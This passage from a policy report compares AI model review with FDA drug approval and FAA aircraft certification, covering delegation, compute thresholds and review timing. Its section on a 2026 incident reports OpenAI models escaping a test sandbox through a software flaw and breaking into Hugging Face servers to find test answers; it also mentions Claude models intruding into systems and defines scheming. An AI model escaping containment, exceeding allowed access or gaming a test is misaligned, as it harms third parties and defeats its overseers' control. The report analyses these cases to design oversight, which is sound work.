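The FDA has recently loosened its approval practice, mostly under Marty Makary, its commissioner until May 2026. In June 2025 it began offering vouchers for reviews lasting one to two months. A drug can qualify by serving one of five national priorities, including affordability and domestic manufacturing as well as medical need. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists nine approvals by mid-July 2026 and states that the usual scientific standards apply.

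CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, worries that non-scientific considerations will affect the reviews. Ten of the first 22 drugs to receive vouchers belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. This doesn't prove favoritism, since affordability is one of the official criteria. But an AI office with similarly loose criteria for a fast review would raise the same suspicion, especially if developers were negotiating with the White House about other matters.

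In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would by default require one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two pivotal trials. They acknowledged that this makes false positives more likely. An inert drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, but about a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing beneficial in both of two trials (0.025 × 0.025).

Suppose 500 useless drugs and 500 useful ones enter final testing, and each trial passes a useful drug 90 percent of the time and a useless one 2.5 percent of the time. One trial would pass 450 useful drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones. Requiring two successful trials would pass 405 useful drugs and probably no useless ones. Prasad and Makary argue that laboratory evidence can now catch many of the mistakes that a second trial would, and that two badly designed trials are no better than one. But a second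 trial run by different people can reveal a flaw in the first that careful statistics would not fix.

The announcement partly described existing FDA practice. Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a novel drug's approval was one.

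The agency also relaxed its demands for rare-disease drugs. Draft guidance from February 2026 explains how companies can support treatments that have too few patients for a randomized trial. In October the FDA said it would "reimagine" how it regulates rare-disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

Many of these policies may not last. Makary often announced them in articles, podcasts and press releases rather than through formal rulemaking, which makes them easy to reverse and harder to defend in court, according to *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (Turow, 2026). After he resigned, his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, disavowed some of them in an unreleased letter to a member of Congress, BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) reported. It is unclear how firm the one-trial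 default is. Diamantas is now leaving too, and Sara Brenner has taken over as acting commissioner, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

An AI office that issued its test and rubric as regulations would have to take public comments before changing them. If it issued them as informal guidance, developers could face a different standard after every change of leadership.

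### Is a frontier model like a drug?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined "approval regulation", in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants or refuses a license based partly on the results. They concluded that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI poorly. Their reasons included the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about the harms, the possibility that harms spread, and the number of actors building and deploying a model. They didn't rule out approval regulation, and they expected better tests and experience with other AI rules to help it work.

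The FDA decides whether a particular dose of a drug helps patients with a particular condition, rather than whether the drug is safe for every purpose. A general-purpose AI model has no such stated use, since the same model may write software, tutor children and answer questions about viruses. The Senate bill partly avoids this problem by naming the dangers instead of the uses.

The bill therefore resembles the 1938 drug law, which required safety but not effectiveness. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators should examine both together and that AI policy has concentrated too much on risk. One practical reason to agree is that the FDA can accept a dangerous cancer drug because it knows how the drug helps patients, whereas an office that never looks at a model's benefits can't judge how much risk to accept. But measuring the benefits of a general-purpose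 model would be a huge task, and users can find out fairly quickly whether a model writes good software, though not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon.

A drug also has a fixed composition. Each pill should match the ones in the trial, and a company that wants to change the formula has to go back to the FDA. AI developers, by contrast, routinely retrain their models, adjust the safeguards and connect the models to new tools. Other companies build products on these models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which applies lessons from the FDA to general-purpose models, makes separate recommendations for each layer of this supply chain. An AI office would need to decide which companies must ask for a new review after a change.

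Drug trials have endpoints that doctors can measure, such as survival, blood pressure or the size of a tumor. Part of this method carries over to AI. The Senate bill's baseline risk works like a control group, because testers can give one group of novices the model, give another only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Testers can't let anyone carry out the attack, so the result is always a surrogate endpoint, and no later trial can ethically confirm it. With very rare diseases, the FDA can fill such gaps with knowledge of the genetic defect that a treatment corrects, but nobody understands frontier models well enough to supply the equivalent.

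Drugs and AI models also harm different people. A patient and a doctor can weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model never agreed to its use. Consent and warning labels, which medicine relies on heavily, would do little to protect them.

The FDA's practice of exposing people to a drug in stages is easier to borrow. A developer could release a model first to a small group of vetted testers, then to selected customers, and finally to the public, with a review at each step. If problems appeared, the developer could stop at any stage before publishing the weights.

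The FDA's record-keeping requirements would also transfer to AI. In *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?*, the AI Now Institute reports that a group of experts on drugs and AI thought FDA-style documentation alone would be a major advance. Developers would have to write down what they tested and what they found, and investigators could use those records after an accident, even if the office had no power to stop a release.

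## How does the FAA certify an aircraft?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design, the factory that builds it and each finished plane before the plane can carry passengers. This is premarket approval, as with drugs, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Aviation is therefore the closest American precedent for the 2024 Senate bill, under which AI developers would test their own models, and for the later bills that rely on private verifiers.

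### Three certificates

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Before it does, the manufacturer and the FAA settle which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, through calculations, laboratory tests or test flights. The FAA's *How it Works* divides the process into seven phases, beginning with a briefing on the proposed aircraft.

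A production certificate lets the company build copies of the approved design. The FAA audits the company's quality system before issuing the certificate, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Finally, each plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to operate.

A factory can build a sound design badly, or faithfully reproduce a dangerous one. The Boeing 737 MAX has had both kinds of failure.

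The design rules for large airliners are mostly in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers matters such as wing strength and cockpit warnings. One rule ties the permitted probability of a failure to its consequences. A failure that would probably destroy the plane must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours. If a false sensor reading would have that effect, a sensor that gives one every 100,000 hours is 10,000 times too unreliable, unless something else can catch the error. But if pilots can easily correct the failure, one such sensor may be enough. The reliability required therefore depends heavily on how the manufacturer classifies each failure.

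A company can also amend an old type certificate instead of seeking a new one. It must generally bring the parts it changes, and the parts those changes affect, up to current standards, but the rest can stay under older ones. The MAX was the twelfth variation on a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. The rules make an exception where meeting a current standard would be impractical. The FAA used this exception to let Boeing leave out of the MAX a modern system that helps pilots rank cockpit alerts by urgency, though every other line of Boeing airliners has one.

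### Why Boeing employees work for the FAA

The law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private persons, and the agency has done so for more than fifty years. It has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the product better. As planes became more complex, the FAA delegated more. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate such work.

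In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a company run a unit of employees who make findings on the agency's behalf. During the MAX project, Boeing's employees in this role were called authorized representatives, and they were supposed to represent the FAA even though Boeing paid them. The agency meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and handle anything novel or critical to safety itself, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

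In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. Many of these tasks are routine, so the figures don't measure how much risk the FAA handed over. The danger is that the agency will fail to recognize which tasks are not routine.

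### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus, the A320neo. The MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The software relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

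A single false reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong. Boeing didn't classify MCAS as critical to safety, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize the problem and counteract it. Federal guidance sets the assumed response time at four seconds.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Four authorized representatives knew of the result; House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
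| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | An authorized representative agreed to the plan; investigators found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| March 2016 | Managers give MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed | The officials handling the pilots' manual did not know |
| Hours later | Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed, still unaware of the redesign |
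| Later in 2016 | An authorized representative worries about repeated activations and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the FAA |

Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result, and the House committee acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. The FAA certified the plane on March 8, 2017.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabilizer and landed safely. Afterward, the captain reported several warnings but not the step that had saved the plane. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

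The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a runaway stabilizer. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix to the software, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On March 10, 2019, another bad sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

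### Was delegation to blame?

The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much, and it described the agency as suffering from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure." Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but in a 2020 draft survey, 43 percent of respondents in the FAA's safety branch also thought the agency delegated too much.

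The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, was less critical of delegation itself. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely enough involved. On the MAX, the FAA was not involved enough and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Its Boeing office may have had too few specialists. Boeing's documents were fragmented, and some still described the earlier, milder version of MCAS.

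The evidence fits the panel's view somewhat better. Even if the FAA had kept the MCAS work, an FAA engineer who received the same outdated documents might well have approved it. But the conflict of interest helps explain why the documents were outdated and why people who had doubts did not share them outside the company.

The panel also found that the FAA had followed its process for changed designs, but that the process was inadequate because it didn't require anyone to examine how all the changes worked together. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations. If so, a plane can pass every required test and still be dangerous when no rule covers the way it fails.

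### The 2020 reforms and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf at the largest manufacturers, and it is illegal for a supervisor to interfere with their work. The agency can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

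The act gave manufacturers two years before any newly certified airliner would need a modern alerting system. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were going to miss that deadline, so Congress waived it in December 2022. In return, Boeing must retrofit planes with other safety improvements within three years of the MAX 10's certification, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. Under Boeing's proposal, these include a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which can check the physical sensors' readings, and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings (Federal Register, 2025).

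The FAA approved the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other critical areas. It approved the MAX 10 on October 20 (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines*, 2026).

Meanwhile, a MAX had failed for a different reason. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Eight of the 177 people aboard suffered minor injuries, CBS News reported. Boeing workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. They hadn't documented the work, so no quality inspector checked it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

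In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so a government inspector had cleared the plane in this accident, and delegation of the final check can't explain it. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft can't see bolts behind a wall panel. Investigators found that the FAA's earlier inspections and audits of the factory had also been ineffective, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

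The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 planes a month. It has since relaxed its controls. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years, and from September 29 Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 planes. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates on July 20, 2026. By then the production cap had risen to 47 a month, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

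Alternating weeks was a sensible but rough experiment. It showed that Boeing's inspectors did about as well as the FAA's when they knew the FAA was watching, but not that either group would catch another set of missing bolts. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time earlier in the production process, where they would have a better chance of catching such defects. The FAA also keeps some checks for itself. Boeing's new 737 assembly line still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

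### The institutions around the FAA

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the door plug. It determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes, but it can't write rules, ground planes or fine anyone. In the 1970s, Congress separated the board from the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. An FAA team investigating the door plug would have had to judge its own colleagues' inspections.

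Manufacturers and airlines lend technical experts to NTSB investigations, but the board writes the conclusions. Courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. The FAA must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them or take years to act. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people, the board quickly urged the FAA to reduce flammable vapor in tanks, but the FAA did not issue a rule requiring this until 2008. More recently, the FAA made Boeing adopt some of the board's recommendations before it would approve the MAX 7.

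Accidents are rare, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching an airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

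The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power over them, took over the program the following year. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, and NASA removes the names before sharing it. The FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional mistake if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People have filed roughly two million reports, but they help only if someone acts on them. In November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash, an American captain used the system to complain that the MAX's manual was badly inadequate.

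Congress has also tried to make safety the FAA's clear priority. Until 1996 the law required the agency both to promote and to regulate aviation, much like the old Atomic Energy Commission. After a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida that May, killing 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air commerce from the FAA's mandate, although the law still requires the agency to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics". But as at the NRC, changing the mandate wasn't enough to change the agency's habits. Two decades later, investigators of the MAX crashes found the FAA deferring to Boeing.

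### How much has certification improved safety?

Commercial flying in the United States has become very safe. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95 percent in twenty years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines made more than 10 million flights a year, and only one passenger was killed in the whole period. That run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died.

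The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits certification with a major role in this record. The size of that role is hard to determine because pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance, weather forecasting and engines all improved over the same decades, and airlines have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes. The 2025 collision happened in crowded airspace, where even a perfectly certified plane can be in danger.

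The MAX offers some indirect evidence, because it flew with the same airlines, airports and controllers as other jets but had a dangerous design that certification had failed to catch. By March 2019 it had suffered two fatal crashes in fewer than a million flights, a rate at least five times the worldwide average of one in every 2.5 to 3 million. Two crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the other safeguards can't reliably make up for a bad design. So certification is probably necessary to the safety record but not the main reason it improved.

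### Delegation and investigation for AI

Under the 2024 Senate bill, the people testing a model would work for the developer and answer only to it, so they would have even less duty to the government than Boeing's authorized representatives had. The office could demand more material, but it wouldn't know to ask for a disturbing internal result that nobody had mentioned. One remedy, modeled on the 2020 aviation law, would be to require developers to disclose all safety-critical findings, including those from tests the office didn't order.

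Private verifiers are more independent, especially if the government assigns them, but they would still depend on the developer's description of its product. Boeing reduced scrutiny of MCAS by presenting it as part of an existing system, and an AI developer could likewise present a much more capable model as a minor update.

A more basic difficulty with delegating AI reviews is that delegation works best for routine findings against detailed rules, such as whether a bracket can bear a given load. The FAA intended its own staff to review novel and critical features, and almost everything in a frontier model that matters for CBRN and cyber risks is novel. An AI office could reasonably let developers run and document standard tests, but it would need to examine new capabilities and the main safeguards itself.

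No AI equivalent of the NTSB exists. California requires large developers to report serious incidents, but a report from the company involved is not an independent investigation. When Claude models broke into other organizations' systems, the public learned about it from Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to the Commerce Department, which would also oversee the verifiers and so might have to investigate its own mistakes.

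An AI investigator would face some problems that the NTSB doesn't. A plane crash is obvious and leaves wreckage and flight recorders, while a developer may not notice for weeks that someone has misused its model. Investigators could examine the logs if the model runs on the developer's servers, but there may be none if an attacker has downloaded the weights. The door-plug investigation took 17 months. A developer might replace a model several times in that period, so the most useful findings would concern how companies test and monitor their models rather than the flaws of a particular one.

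Confidential reporting would be easier to copy. Engineers could describe near misses, such as a test environment that accidentally gave a model internet access, to a body with no power to punish them or their employers. That body could then warn other developers without naming the source. The Commerce testing center has no enforcement powers, so it could do this now, but many AI employees would probably want legal protection from retaliation before they used it.

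## Which models and risks should be reviewed, and when?

An office could use a training compute threshold to find the few developers it needs to watch, but compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The timing of the review matters even more. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A pre-release review would not have covered the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

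### What does a compute threshold catch?

Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take, and an agency can check the estimate against the developer's hardware. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that regulators who use this measure need not reassess a model after each round of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model).

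The 2024 U.S. Senate bill sets its reporting line for data centers at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a center could reach the compute threshold in about 11.6 days at full theoretical speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a more realistic run at 40 percent of capacity would take about 29 days. The office would therefore learn from the reports where someone could train a covered model within a month, but it would not learn of a center with 90 percent of that capacity, which would need only about 32 days.

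The first model known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In mid-2025 the research group listed 33 models above 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but only two above 10^26. One of the two, Claude Opus 4, may have fallen below 10^26, because Epoch AI estimated that its training had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

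Epoch AI also projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 in later years.

| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median projection implies about 68 new models a year from 2027 to 2030. If the office spent 90 days on each, it would have about 17 reviews open at any time. The projection doesn't count new versions of the same base model separately.

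The projection may be too high. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that the most capable systems are the least transparent. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, but developers may have kept larger ones secret. Outsiders therefore can't count the models that now exceed the threshold, but an office could if it had the power to demand the figures from developers.

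### Cheaper training and distillation

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to shape how it reasons and answers. Most used to spend about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. From late 2024, new post-training methods let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations might then need little more than 3 × 10^25 and fall well below the threshold.

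This probably happened with GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although OpenAI had trained it with less computation. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25. If that is right, neither bill's threshold would have covered OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. Grok 4, meanwhile, was far above the line but not markedly better than GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

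*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes larger pre-training runs are the main source of progress, and that such developments have undermined this assumption. The objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill on private verification, because it also counts computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs. But neither bill counts the computation a model uses while working on a task, which can also make it more capable.

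Distillation opens a larger gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 4 × 10^25. The 2024 Senate bill would cover neither, because the first isn't available to outside users and the second is below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still have duties because of the first model, but it could release the second without a safety report.

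Congress could add the teacher model's operations to the student's total. That would work within one company, but a startup that bought a few thousand answers from a competitor's model shouldn't have to count all of that model's operations. The law would need to specify how much training data from another model is enough to matter.

### Should the trigger be money or ability?

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by compute and finances. A developer enters the lowest tier when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The higher tiers depend on the revenue and AI development spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

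| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, reports on internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed private verifier |

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the spending test as a way to leave startups alone. Spending also doesn't necessarily fall when training gets cheaper, an advantage he didn't mention. Although GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

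The revenue test is harder to defend. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on models for its own research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It wouldn't have to send reports on internal use to the government, even though it would use its models only internally. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test.

The Commerce official in charge could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years, but only to decide whether an increase is warranted. Allowing increases makes sense for the office's workload, because the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year and fixed thresholds would soon cover many ordinary models. But better methods also reduce the computation needed for a dangerous ability. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a pathogen, the official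 would have to ask Congress to change the law.

Executive Order 14409 avoids these problems by using measured cyber ability as its trigger. A test can catch a small but dangerous model and exclude a large, harmless one. However, someone still has to decide which models to test, and the result depends on the quality of the test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute thresholds may be most useful for initially identifying models that need further evaluation.

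An office could combine all three. Compute or spending would determine which developers had to submit their models for testing, and the results would determine how closely the office examined each model. The office would also need the power to designate a model below the threshold if there was evidence that it was dangerous.

### Weapons and hacking, or more?

The 2024 Senate bill limits required testing to CBRN and cyber risks. This makes sense partly because the government has specialists in these weapons and classified knowledge that AI developers lack. A short list also limits the office's power. If officials could block a model for spreading misinformation or showing political bias, each administration would be tempted to use that power against companies it disliked.

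Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose a much longer list of risks for their testing program in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update, the list includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. Loss of control means a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't reliably stop it. A scheming model hides its aims from the people overseeing it.

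These risks don't all belong in the same review. Damage to competition or civil liberties usually builds up over time and depends on how companies and officials use a model, so a test before release would reveal little. Other agencies and the courts can also deal with it as it appears. But a model that escapes control could cause serious harm in a few days, possibly before anyone outside the company knew it existed. This is a strong reason to add loss of control, but not the other risks, to the Senate bill's list.

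The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this middle course, since its definition of a catastrophe includes harm from models that evade control. The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. So a developer couldn't excuse its model's instructions for making a nerve agent by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same ones.

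The risk from AI that speeds up AI research is harder to classify. Faster research doesn't injure anyone by itself, and it could produce better safeguards as well as more dangerous models. The main danger for a regulator is that developers could build several generations of models in the time it takes to examine one. An office could review developers earlier and more often if their models can speed up research, without treating that ability as grounds for a ban. The argument for a ban depends on the stronger claim that people would become unable to supervise the process at all.

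### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. To see their full ability, it turned off some of the safeguards in its customer versions and ran the models in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models could still download software packages through a server running Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test.

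According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in, it wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were only trying to solve the test.

Two models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had opened to a limited group on June 26 (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)). Its public release was set for July 9 (Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026)), two days before the break-in began. The other was a research prototype, which did most of the hacking. A week after its first statement, OpenAI clarified that it had never intended to release the prototype. Fortune's (2026) description of it as an "even more powerful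 unreleased model" could suggest a product awaiting launch.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | During a training run, a model tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| By May 26 | Other models succeed |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test; they decide not to stop it |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that models have taken over the Artifactory server and shuts it down |
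| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Models reach the internet through a different flaw |
| July 9 | Scheduled public release of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July 11–13 | Models break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in |

So a review at release would never have happened for the prototype. It could have taken place in time for Sol, but it would probably have focused on the version customers would get, with the safeguards on. OpenAI showed the government Sol's capabilities before the broad release, according to Notebookcheck, but that didn't prevent the break-in.

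An incident-reporting rule might have done more. If the takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5 had counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours, by July 8, three days before the models got into Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it had contained the problem by shutting down the server. To stop the intrusion, the government would also have had to read the report and act on it within those three days.

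Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Such a power works only if someone notices the danger in time, and OpenAI did not recognize its models' role until a week after the break-in had ended.

### When should the office look?

Before training begins, an office could inspect where the developer will train and test the model, much as the NRC examines a reactor's site and design before construction. It couldn't yet test the model itself, and developers can't reliably predict everything a model will be able to do. But it could check whether the sandbox has an opening to the internet, who receives security alerts and who has authority to stop a run. OpenAI's models first escaped containment in May, so containment rules should apply from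 the start of training. Kelley reported in August that Representative Subramanyam had proposed adding containment to the FRONTIER Act, which would address this problem.

A review before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, would have covered the prototype. But the models escaped during a test of dangerous abilities, the kind of test such a review would require. More testing in a poorly sealed environment would have created more chances to escape, so the office should approve the containment before it requires the tests.

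Reviewing every internal version would also slow research badly, because developers make many and discard most of them. The office could limit these reviews to models that a developer wants to give new permissions, such as internet access or the ability to change the company's own software. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries of internal risks would burden developers less, but an emergency could easily begin and end between them. Models had first reached the internet by May 26, and the break-in ended only 48 days after that date.

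Release remains the right moment to examine misuse, because that is when people outside the developer get access. After release, the difficulty is deciding which changes require another review. The 2024 Senate bill has no clause on updates, but it defines a developer as anyone who trains or "fine-tunes" a covered model. Under a literal reading, a small company that adapted a very large open model for hospital paperwork would take on the same duties as the laboratory that built it. This fits poorly with the bill's statement that new rules should not keep new companies out.

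The FRONTIER Act requires a new report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. The Act's examples are adding a feature, giving customers a new way to fine-tune the model, and publishing the weights. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. Those criteria should also cover removing a safeguard, which can make a model more dangerous without giving it new abilities.

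### Why open weights need a separate decision

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. Other people's copies remain after the developer deletes the original, and a court order against the developer won't remove copies held by people it can't identify. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, so protecting them matters long before release.

Safeguards are also much weaker in an open model. A developer can screen requests with a separate program on its servers, but someone with the weights can run the model without that program or retrain it to stop refusing requests. An office should therefore judge an open model largely by what it can do without safeguards, even if the same model would pass as a hosted service.

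Open weights do have benefits, as the break-in showed. Hugging Face countered the attack with a Chinese model running on its own equipment, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A company with its own copy of a model doesn't need another company's permission to use it in an emergency, and doesn't have to send that company sensitive security records. The example also shows the limits of an American review, since a developer in China can publish weights that people everywhere can download.

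For American models, the office could treat hosting and publishing the weights as two decisions. A developer would first offer the model from its servers for several months, while the office watched for misuse and tested the model with its safeguards removed. The office would decide about the weights only after that. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report at that point but no delay. A waiting period would burden small developers more than large ones, because those without enough servers would have to find a partner to host the model.

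## Can today's tests support a decision to permit or prohibit a model?

Today's tests can justify prohibiting a model when they reveal a dangerous ability or a safeguard that fails. They are much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a model that fails a dangerous task in the laboratory may succeed with better tools, a more skilled user or more attempts. An office would therefore need a rule for making decisions when the evidence is incomplete.

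### What automated tests measure

An automated test, or benchmark, gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results by computer. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can.

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, used benchmarks to evaluate models from three Chinese companies against American models.

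| Model and date of report | Ability | Safeguards |
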